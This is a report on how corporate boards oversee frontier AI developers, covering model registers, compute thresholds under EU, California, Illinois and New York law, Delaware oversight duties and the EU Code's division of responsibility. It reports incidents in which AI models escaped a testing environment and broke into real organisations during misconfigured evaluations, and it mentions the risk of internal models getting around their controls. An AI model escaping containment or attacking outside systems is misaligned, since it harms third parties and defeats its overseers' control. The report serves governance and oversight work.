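# Board Oversight of Frontier AI Models: Portfolio Reviews, Escalation Triggers and the Evidence Directors Need

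## What it means for a board to oversee AI models

In board oversight of frontier AI models, a company's directors supervise how its executives handle the dangers of the AI systems the company builds. The directors choose the chief executive, make sure they will hear about serious problems in time, and step in when the executives' response is inadequate. They do not train or test the models themselves. Most of the ideas come from older sources: company law, internal audit, international standards for management systems, and the record of companies whose products killed people while the board heard nothing about the danger.

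A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes general-purpose systems as ones that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks. Some laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act has its own category for the most capable general-purpose models, the *model with systemic risk*, and places extra duties on their developers.

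A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. The framework usually names *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. For example, a threshold might be that a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. A threshold has an effect only if someone runs the test, someone recognises what the result means, and someone with authority acts on it, even when that is expensive.

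The worked examples use one invented developer with five models: A, a public flagship; B, a small model distilled from a larger one (trained to imitate it); C, a research model that only staff use; D, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run; and E, a model still in training.

### The people and the three lines

Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, who together form the board. EU texts call the board the management body in its supervisory function. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it answers to the shareholders. Because the full board meets only a few times a year, it may delegate closer oversight of AI risk to a board safety committee, a group of directors who receive reports on that risk. The operational teams that train, test, release and monitor the models work under the chief executive.

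The directors have authority over model E, but the people who know the most about it work well below them in the organization. Nearly everything the directors know about the model comes from people who want it to succeed, or from those people's subordinates.

The three lines model is the standard answer to that difficulty in banking and many other industries. The Institute of Internal Auditors set it out in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who take the risk in their work. Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) identifies this line with operational management, which is ultimately responsible for setting up the risk management system. At the invented developer, it includes the team training model E and the executive who runs that team. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who monitor and challenge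 the first. They set limits, read the test results and dispute them where necessary. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two have done what they claim. Auditors need a way to report to the board without going through the managers they are auditing.

Schuett (2022) argues in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the three lines model could expose gaps in risk coverage, make risk management more effective and help the board oversee management. The model assigns responsibility for this work but does not include a method for measuring whether an AI system can help build a weapon. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly recommends defining the roles of the board, senior management and audit in writing, and managing testing separately from development so that testers can correct the course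 independently.

The separation is harder to achieve in practice than on an organisation chart, because few people can judge whether a dangerous-capability test was any good, and many of them will be working on the models. If the second line cannot run or rerun a test, it can only check whether the first line's report seems complete. A board should therefore find out what its second line can do, as well as whether it has one.

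### Management review under ISO/IEC 42001

A company that already holds a regular top-level meeting on AI risk may mistake it for board oversight. The confusion usually comes from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition, covers how to establish, maintain and continually improve such a system.

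Clause 9.3 of ISO 42001 requires top management, which in a developer means the chief executive and the senior executives, to review the AI management system at planned intervals. StartISO's *Module 5*, a training guide, gives quarterly or annually as typical. According to ISO Docs' *ISO 42001 Clause 9.3.1 General*, a vendor's guide, the executives judge whether the system remains suitable, adequate and effective. The guide suggests using trend data, internal audits and feedback from users. The first required input is the status of actions from earlier reviews. Another page from the same vendor, *ISO 42001 Clause 9.3.2 Management Review Inputs*, adds whether the system has met its objectives.

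ISO/IEC 27001, the sister standard for information security, has a fuller list of review inputs. Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* explains that ISO gives its management standards a common structure, so the two reviews are similar but not identical. ISMS.online lists the security review's inputs as earlier actions with proof of closure, changes in context and risk, stakeholder feedback, performance data and progress against objectives. The outputs, according to ISMS Copilot, are decisions on improvements, on changes to the system and on resources. These are commercial guides, and a company seeking certification should work from the standard itself.

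Suppose the executives of the invented developer learn at their quarterly review that one action from the last review is overdue, that attackers are getting past model A's safeguards more often than before, and that internal audit found untested changes to model B. They approve two more testers and a new rule on retesting, and they put off a request for better monitoring of model C. All of this is proper management, but the executives are assessing a system that they built, staffed and funded.

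The board has to judge whether these executives are managing the risk well enough to be left to it, and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard does not settle that. The Cloud Security Alliance describes top management's commitment as the requirement and the board's involvement as a further benefit "if possible", so a company could presumably earn its certificate without its directors taking any part. Ziosi and colleagues also count the standard among those that primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, and a review can satisfy it without anyone asking about a capability threshold.

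Still, the review is among the best sources of evidence a board can get. The directors of the invented developer should receive the review's decisions, the overdue action and, above all, the request that the executives deferred, because the deferral shows how the executives weigh safety against cost. The directors can also add items to the next review's agenda and expect an answer by a set date. They should not accept the review's minutes as proof that the system works, since the executives who wrote them are the people the board supervises.

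### The duty of oversight in Delaware

The most developed American rules on board oversight come from Delaware, where many large companies have their legal home, and are known by the name of a 1996 case, *Caremark*. According to the law firm Akin, directors may be liable if they fail to implement or monitor systems meant to secure compliance with the law and to inform the board of risks. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court placed this duty under the duty of loyalty, because a breach requires bad faith. This matters because a Delaware company may excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

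Under *Stone*, directors can breach their duty of oversight either by failing completely to set up a reporting system or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The second breach usually involves ignoring "red flags", warnings so plain that inaction implies a decision not to act.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* gave the first branch its force. A shareholder sued after a 2015 listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Chief Justice Strine (2019), writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court, let the claim go forward. Inspectors had been citing the company's plants since 2009 for faults such as condensation dripping into cartons. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Management received the results, but the board minutes do not mention them. The directors heard about sanitation once, in September 2014,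 when the vice president of operations told them that an outside audit had gone well. According to the complaint and the minutes, they first discussed listeria two days after the first recall.

Strine wrote that Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no process requiring management to report on it, and no schedule for considering it. The minutes did not record management's warnings, the directors heard good news but not the worse news, and there was no regular discussion of food safety at meetings. The directors replied that the company had safety manuals, that regulators inspected the plants, and that management often briefed them on operations. The court rejected this argument because compliance with routine regulation showed, at best, that management was following the rules, not that the board had a way of knowing whether the food was safe. The court called food safety "mission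 critical" for the company's only product.

An AI developer could give almost the same defence by saying that it has published a safety framework, outside testers examine its models, it files what regulators require, and its chief executive talks about safety at board meetings. None of this shows that a bad test result would reach a director.

Boeing's directors faced claims under both branches. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, allowed most of the shareholders' suit to proceed. According to the D&O Diary (2021), a blog on directors' liability, the court found it adequately alleged that the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags about safety between the two crashes. The case then settled for a payment of $237.5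 million to the company and a set of governance changes: a board committee for aerospace safety, reporting duties towards it, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate people as chief executive and chair (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The money went to Boeing because such suits are *derivative*, meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

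In the 2023 *McDonald's* litigation, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. For an AI developer, this matters most in the middle of the hierarchy. A safety executive who sees a red flag in their area of responsibility and keeps it from the board may personally be in breach of that duty, regardless of what the directors knew.

### Why these claims rarely succeed

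The *Caremark* court called the theory possibly the hardest in corporation law on which to win. One obstacle is that before suing on the company's behalf, shareholders must ask the board to sue or show with specific facts that its members could not judge the request impartially. They must gather those facts before they can compel testimony, mostly from minutes and board papers that the law lets them inspect. The larger obstacle is showing bad faith, which requires that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

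Most boards can also point to some oversight system. In *Stone*, the company paid $50 million after its staff broke bank secrecy rules, but the directors won because they had put real resources and procedures into compliance. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose because they must concede that there was a relevant committee, a reporting protocol or an outside monitor.

Boeing's second case shows how far that protection reaches. In January 2024 a door plug blew off a 737-9 MAX over Oregon because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not replaced them. Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. Boeing had by then set up the board oversight of safety that it had lacked before 2019. Directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received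 a risk register, and incident reports were meant to inform directors of significant events within 24 hours where practicable. The plaintiffs drew 95 pages of alleged red flags from these records. Zurn concluded that they were treating good reporting as evidence of disloyalty, and noted the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) adds that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

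The ruling also rests on a distinction between business risk and legal risk. Directors have wide discretion over business risk, but they may not knowingly break the law. In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden draw from the opinion four conditions for a red flag. The warning must show an unmistakable need to act, the directors must have seen it, it must resemble the misconduct that later caused the harm, and it must go beyond routine business risk.

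In dismissing the case, the court did not find that Boeing's oversight had worked. After the blowout, the aviation regulator alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and accident investigators wrote of "systemic nonconformance issues". Workers had not recorded removing the bolts, so nobody could have learned of the danger to that aircraft from a report based on those records. Directors had received papers in 2022 and 2023 on persistent failures in "stamping", the process by which employees certify finished steps and document the removal of parts. The court held that these papers did not show a need for the board to act, but a director concerned with safety rather than liability might have asked what else was going unrecorded.

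Shareholders have fared better in other recent cases. According to Yim and colleagues, the court in the 2025 *Regions Bank* decision accepted that a whistleblower's complaint could be a red flag and that several weak warnings could together amount to one. The board did end an unlawful practice, but it took a year and a half while the company looked for a way to replace the revenue, and the delay supported an inference of bad faith. A claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first involving a public company's director to do so, according to a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In January 2026 the court let another claim proceed over sexual misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

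Nobody yet knows how the duty applies to AI safety. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote on May 14, 2026 that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. The closest suits this year are about copyright. Shareholders sued directors and officers of Adobe in April (The D&O Diary, 2026), and a similar action followed in June against directors and officers of Microsoft (The D&O Diary, 2026). The trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI did not settle how the duty applies either. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complains that the jury considered whether Musk had been wronged and not whether the public had, and calls for courts to examine how boards make decisions of this kind.

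If a case does come, the outcome will probably depend largely on whether the court sees the risk as a business risk or a legal one. A court could easily regard the safety of a frontier model as mission critical to its developer. But where no statute addresses a particular danger, the directors' response to it looks like a business judgment, and courts defer to those. Each new AI law turns some business risks into legal ones. A board that knowingly left an unlawful deployment running until its replacement was ready would look more like the board in *Regions Bank* than like Boeing's.

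So the law sets a low minimum standard. It gives directors good reason to have a committee, a schedule, a reporting protocol and honest minutes, but very little guidance on how to tell whether the reports are any good.

### A portfolio is more than a series of launches

A board's duty of oversight concerns a continuing flow of information. Many directors first encounter AI safety when they are asked to approve a model's release. The request comes with a date, test results and a recommendation, and the directors approve, reject or postpone the release. This is a useful control, but much of what can go wrong with a model falls outside those documents.

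The hypothetical developer will keep model C inside the company permanently, and model E may be dangerous months before anyone proposes to release it. In *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Maciejko and three co-authors cite Mythos Preview, an AI model that broke out of its testing environment. A board that waits for a release decision will learn of such an event late, if at all.

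Other risks arise after the decision. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in service, and the alleged red flags of the second failing appeared between them, when no approval was pending. An AI model's risks also change after release, as the developer updates safeguards and connects the model to new tools, and as users find attacks that testers missed. The developer of model D cannot take back the released weights, so if a problem is discovered later, the board has fewer options than it had on the day of release.

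The models also share components and staff. Suppose the invented developer's board approved model A in January and model B in February, each on sound evidence, and both use the same filter to block dangerous requests. In March a researcher defeats the filter on A. If the board reviews models only at launch, nobody has to report this to it, since neither model is up for approval, and A's team may fix A without telling B's. In a portfolio review, the directors would ask which other models depend on the filter, whether C or E has the same weakness, and whether the staff who must repair A are also due to test E.

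Maciejko and his co-authors, who write mainly for companies that use AI, recommend treating AI risk as a portfolio, with explicit zones of acceptable and unacceptable use and a named executive accountable for every high-impact system. Few boards are close to doing this. Maciejko and his co-authors cite surveys in which only 26% of directors said their boards discuss AI at every meeting and 27% said AI governance was formally in their committee charters. Developers of frontier models may well do better, but the surveys do not report on them separately.

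The second Boeing case shows a drawback of the portfolio view. Five models produce far more findings than one, and directors who receive all of them will be no better able to act than if they received none. The company has to know exactly which models it has and decide in advance which findings go to the board.

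## Listing the models and recording the legal status of each

A *model register* is a company's list of all its models, with the owner, use, safeguards, test results and legal status of each. Directors will seldom read all of it, but most of what they read depends on it. If a model is missing from the register, nobody schedules its tests or tells the board that they did not happen.

### How banks list their models

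Banks use many statistical models, for example to value assets or estimate how much capital they need, and US regulators have long expected them to keep an inventory of these models. From 2011 the main text was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which covered models in use, under development or recently retired. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the guidance jointly and published the details in OCC (2011). Under the guidance, one named party keeps the inventory for the whole firm, even if each business line has its own. Any variation that needs separate validation gets its own entry, cross-referenced to related models. Each entry gives the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, its inputs (including other models), its last update, exceptions to policy, the people responsible, and past and planned validation dates. Internal audit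 checks that the inventory is accurate and complete.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this text with the much looser SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes keeping an inventory of models under development or in use as common industry practice, and calls for enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. The inventory passage no longer mentions retired models or lists the fields, and the governance chapter no longer has a section on the board. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, although KPMG reports that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on both.

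The 2011 text is therefore more useful in practice to an AI developer than its replacement. The developer still has to adapt it, because bank validation mostly tests whether a model's estimates are right, whereas a frontier model may be dangerous because it works well.

### Which models belong on the list

A sensible rule is to list every set of model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) that someone could run and that differs enough from the others to need its own tests. Such a list includes several kinds of model that a list of products would leave out.

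Only staff use Model C, so the company does not "deploy" it under SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, and owes no public transparency report on it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy). But its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If other developers do something similar, an internal model may get less scrutiny than a public one while having access to more sensitive systems.

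Model E is still in training and exists as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Most are backups that nobody will run. A checkpoint should go on the register once staff test it, use it for other work or train another model from it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers set points in a model's life at which they run lighter evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these points may depend on training compute, development milestones or who has access. A checkpoint that reaches one of these points also needs an entry.

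Fine-tuned variants need their own entries because further training can weaken the original model's safeguards. Open-weight releases such as model D stay on the register permanently. Retired models stay on it for as long as anyone holds the weights, because a thief could still copy the stored file after public access ends.

### What each entry contains

The owner should be one named executive, so that directors know whom to ask when a test is late. The access field covers contractors and partners as well as customers. The tools field shows whether the model can browse the web, run code or operate other systems. A new tool can invalidate an old test result even if the weights have not changed. The entry for the latest tests should give the date, the exact model version and the tools available. OpenAI treats a single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since better methods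 may bring out more, and without a date directors cannot tell how old that lower bound is.

The list should give the name and version of each safeguard, so that staff can find every model that uses it. Each open finding needs a date and a person responsible for closing it. For each jurisdiction, the legal status field should give the model's status, the reason for it and the name of the lawyer who decided. The list should also give the next review date and the events that would bring it forward. Recording the parent model, the test environment and any outside tester helps staff look for a common cause when something goes wrong in more than one model at once.

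An extract from the invented developer's register might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Access and tools | Training compute (FLOP) | Open finding | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public; web and code | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Attackers pass the filter more often | EU systemic risk; below California's figure |
| B | Public; no tools | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Changes not retested | EU general-purpose model |
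| C | Staff; code and internal systems | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Better monitoring deferred | California frontier model; EU status with counsel |
| D | Anyone; any tools users add | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | None | EU general-purpose model, open-weight |
| E | Training team; no tools | 4.8 × 10²⁵ so far; 2.9 × 10²⁶ planned | First dangerous-capability test due | EU notification due; California counts intended compute |

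A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Lawmakers use the number of FLOPs in a model's training as a rough measure of how capable it is likely to be.

### The legal tests

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the EU's thresholds as 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for models presumed to pose systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will meet it, so the duty can arise while a model is still in training, or even at the planning stage. The developer may argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the higher threshold. One of the criteria is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered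 business users in the EU. Model B used about an eighth of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, but if it sells well, its owner needs to track how many registered business users it has in the EU.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become its provider under EU law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set the compute threshold for such a modification at one third of the original model's training compute. For model D, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside companies can calculate this figure only if they know D's training compute, which is a good reason for the developer to publish it. If they cannot know or estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold.

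The EU duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. As of early October 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only two months, so no one yet knows how it will use them. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Companies that signed the Code must also confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch.

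California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure for systemic risk. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers.

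Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act was signed on July 6, 2026. The Senate's text appears to be the one that became law, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the company must give its directors quarterly summaries of what employees have reported through an anonymous internal channel.

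New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), and WXXI News (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the Illinois law largely tracks those of California and New York. The amended New York Act appears to use the same compute and revenue figures as California's. But the bill the legislature first passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, so the company's lawyers should check the final wording before recording B as outside the Act.

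| Status | Threshold | Date | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model | Above 10²³ FLOP | August 2, 2025 | Documentation (with an exemption for free, open-source models without systemic risk) and a copyright policy |
| EU model with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumed), or designation | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Notify the Commission; evaluate and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
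| EU provider by modification | More than one third of the original's compute | August 2, 2025 | A provider's duties for the modified model |
| California frontier developer | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, trained or begun | January 1, 2026 | Transparency report at release; incident reports |
| California large frontier developer | The same, and revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | Also a published framework, risk summaries and regular reports on internal use |
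| New York large developer | Apparently as in California | January 1, 2027; registration from November 2026 | Registration, framework, transparency and incident reports |
| Illinois large frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2027; framework and outside audit from January 1, 2028 | Disclosure statement, transparency and incident reports, reports on internal use; later the framework and audit |

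OpenAI uses one document as both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework. It also keeps an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A register likewise needs separate fields for a model's legal classification and the capabilities found in testing.

### Working out the status of model A

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

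compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these *active* parameters.

Model A has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

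6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 9.6 times the EU figure, which A passed about a tenth of the way through its training. It is 4% below California's figure.

The team then improves A with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to the results. Suppose the attempts come to 2.5 × 10¹² tokens. Generating them costs two operations per parameter per token, and training on them once costs six more, so the total is 8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹²), or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together with the original run:

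9.6 × 10²⁵ + 0.8 × 10²⁵ = 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Model A is now a frontier model under California law. It passed the legal threshold halfway through reinforcement learning, and the engineers would have seen no change on their screens when it did.

The earlier entry also had little margin for error. If the team had undercounted its tokens by a little more than 4%, A would have crossed the threshold before the reinforcement learning began. The formula also leaves out some computation, such as the extra amount that long inputs require. The register should therefore record how staff estimated the figure and how far off it could be, and staff should replace the estimate with metered use where they have it.

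Variants of the same model can differ in legal status. Suppose another team made a customer-service version of A from a checkpoint saved before the reinforcement learning, adding 10²⁴ FLOP. Its total is 9.7 × 10²⁵, so it is not a frontier model in California, although the same work on the later version would have produced one. Nobody can tell these two apart by name or by what they do for customers, so staff need to know the parent model and the running total of compute.

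### Why a change of status should reach the board

A *trigger* is a condition fixed in advance that requires staff to pass a finding to a named higher level. A change in a model's legal status should be a trigger, though companies tend to reserve triggers for bad test results.

In this example, the developer is already a large frontier developer when A crosses California's line, because C is above the line and the company's revenue exceeds $500 million. Its framework must now cover A. Before or when it releases the new version, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and any involvement by outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents involving A to the state. If A had been its first frontier model, the developer would also have had to publish a framework, and SB 53's framework provisions contain no grace period for newly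 qualified developers.

The change moves some of the directors' decisions from business risk to legal risk, the distinction that decided the second Boeing case. In January, directors could reasonably have weighed the costs and benefits of assessing A, but by March the law may require the assessment.

The people who start training runs rarely read statutes, so the trigger has to come before the legal threshold. The hypothetical developer might set one trigger at 90% of any legal compute threshold and another at the approval of any run that would carry a model past one. Model A would have set off the first at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, before anyone scheduled its reinforcement learning. The approval trigger matters for Model E because California's SB 53 counts the compute a developer *intends* to use. Under that wording, a company may become a frontier developer on the first day of a run that will take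 months to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's definition omits the phrase about intention, so the two states may disagree about the date a company becomes a frontier developer.

A model's legal status can also change without anyone modifying the model. A merger can bring in an affiliate whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The Commission can designate a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the state should update its definitions. A company can also lose a status, for example when its revenue falls. Directors should hear about that too, because someone may then propose stopping work that only the law required.

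Another reason to report models that fall just below a legal threshold is that the shortfall may be deliberate. A team that ends its reinforcement learning at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have run out of useful tasks, or it may have wanted to avoid a transparency report. The model is about as dangerous either way. The board does not need to forbid such choices, but it should know when executives make them and why.

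### Risks that no single entry shows

SR 26-2 asks banks to assess *aggregate risk*, which arises when models depend on each other or share data, assumptions or methods, so that one fault affects several at once. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the new guidance for AI developers, even though the guidance excludes the kind of model they build.

Suppose models A, B and C each have a safeguard filter with a 5% chance of being defeated in a given quarter. If the filters are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%, and the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. If all three models use the same filter, both chances are 5%. Sharing a filter makes it less likely that any model's safeguard fails and leaves the company with only one filter to repair, but it makes a total failure 400 times more likely. The real numbers will be less tidy, but the board should still hear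 about a shared filter as one large exposure, which it could not see from three separate reports that each show 5%.

Test environments are easier to overlook because people think of them as the place where risks are found. In 2026, tests in several of them caused harm. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Mythos 5 also produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google models entered outside systems too, while a contractor, Irregular, was testing them.

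These findings are better recorded together than as separate problems with separate models, each with its own owner and repair, because the evaluations were misconfigured. Even if one model had behaved better, the fault would have remained in place for the next. The models still did the damage, and their willingness to attack real targets deserves study. One of the Anthropic models was internal, so a register of public products would have left out part of the pattern.

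Suppose a test of model C at the invented developer reaches the open internet because someone removed a network restriction. The test team can repair the restriction and close the finding in an afternoon. If the register lists the test environment, the second line can also check which other models have run there since the restriction was removed. It finds that model E has run there eleven times and that an outside tester uses a copy of the same setup for model A. Staff can then stop those tests and search the logs. The directors should receive one finding that covers all three models and gives the date the fault began.

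Contractors create a version of this problem that no company can solve with its own records. Meta could not have learned from its own register what happened in a test of a Google model, even though the same firm worked for both. A developer can partly address this by contractually requiring a testing firm to report promptly any containment failure in the tools or environments the firm uses for the developer's models, including a failure found during another client's work. The firm may have to withhold that client's name, but it can still describe the fault.

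## Dividing responsibility between staff, executives and the board

A register can show that models A, C and E all ran in the same faulty test environment, but the developer has to decide in advance who may stop the tests and who can overrule an executive who wants to continue them. The EU has published a detailed template for assigning this authority.

### The four responsibilities in the EU Code

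Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the template for dividing responsibility. Under Measure 8.1, companies that sign the Code must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The measure covers four responsibilities. *Oversight* means supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk. *Ownership* means managing the risk itself, including the response to serious incidents. *Support and monitoring* means helping the owners with those processes and checking how well they work. *Assurance* means telling the directors whether the processes are adequate, based on internal and, where appropriate, external checks.

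The company divides these responsibilities among its directors, executives, operational teams, internal auditors and any external auditors. The Code's term "management body" covers both directors and executives, because national laws differ. Some countries have two boards, one to run the company and one to supervise it. A typical American company has a single board on which the chief executive often sits, so it has to be clear which directors supervise. The Code also accepts another suitable independent body, such as a council, in place of the board.

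Companies may adapt all this to their own structure. A company that wants more certainty can meet four more specific conditions, as appropriate to the risks of its models, and the Code then presumes that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1. The last column shows how the invented developer might meet these conditions.

| Responsibility | Condition for the presumption | Easier rule for smaller companies | Invented developer |
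|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One director may hold it | Board safety committee |
| Ownership | Executives who also run the business that may create the risk; they pass lower-level duties to operational managers | None | Head of research (C and E); head of product (A, B and D) |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run research, product or other core business that may create the risk | At least one individual among the executives | Chief risk officer |
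| Assurance | A party such as the head of internal audit, with an audit function and outside checks as appropriate | The directors periodically assess the processes themselves | Head of internal audit |

The head of research should own model E's risks, even though she is the person who most wants E to succeed, because she decides what E trains on, which tools it gets and when the run stops. If another department owned the risks, she could treat safety as that department's problem, and that department would have no power over those decisions.

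The chief risk officer is there to balance her, and the measure's firmest rule bars the monitoring executive from running research or product at the same time. The rule limits that executive's responsibilities but does not restrict whom the executive reports to. A chief risk officer who reports to the head of research, or whose bonus depends on E's release date, might still satisfy the wording. The invented developer's directors could close the gap by requiring their own consent before anyone dismisses the chief risk officer or changes the terms of the job.

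The third responsibility also combines two tasks that can conflict, building safeguards and monitoring them. Suppose the chief risk officer's staff designed the filter that A, B and C share. They know it better than anyone, but if they also monitor it, they are assessing their own work. The company could have one group build safeguards and another test them, but the chief risk officer would still answer for both. The committee should therefore rely on internal audit or an outside tester, not the risk staff's report, for any safeguard the risk staff built.

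Commitment 8 does not require directors to approve a model's release. The Code treats a safety framework or a *model report* (the document in which a developer explains to the EU AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable) as "confirmed" once it has whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. A company could fulfil Measure 8.1 whether its committee votes on every release or reads a summary twice a year.

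### Resources for the people who check

Under Measure 8.2, management bodies must oversee how the company allocates resources to everyone with one of these responsibilities. The European Commission lists staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Computing power is more specific to AI than staff or money, because testing a large model thoroughly takes the same chips that research teams want for training.

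Suppose the invented developer gives its chief risk officer 2,000 GPU-days a quarter, a GPU-day being one AI chip working for one day. A full set of dangerous-capability tests takes 600 GPU-days on a large model and 150 on a small one. Models A and C each need one full set this quarter, and E needs one at each of two checkpoints. B and D count as small:

4 × 600 + 2 × 150 = 2,700 GPU-days

The team is 700 short. It may drop the second test of E, or run every test with fewer attempts, which makes a dangerous ability easier to miss. Either way, the results in the board papers will look complete. The directors can guard against this by asking for a list of the tests the chief risk officer wanted but did not run, with the name of whoever refused the resources.

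Information is easy to share and to withhold, so the invented developer should give the monitoring staff direct access to E's training logs and test transcripts, not just the training team's summaries. Any refusal should go to the committee.

Measure 8.3 calls on companies to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of indicators. Some are hard to verify, such as leaders setting the right tone. Others produce evidence directors can read: anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and records of whether staff use the internal reporting channels and how the company responds. The examples also include annual notice of the whistleblower policy and no retaliation against people who give authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. A low number of reports may mean that little is wrong or that people are afraid to report. The survey helps directors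 tell which, provided that executives who could look bad in the results do not write the questions.

### The White House Accord

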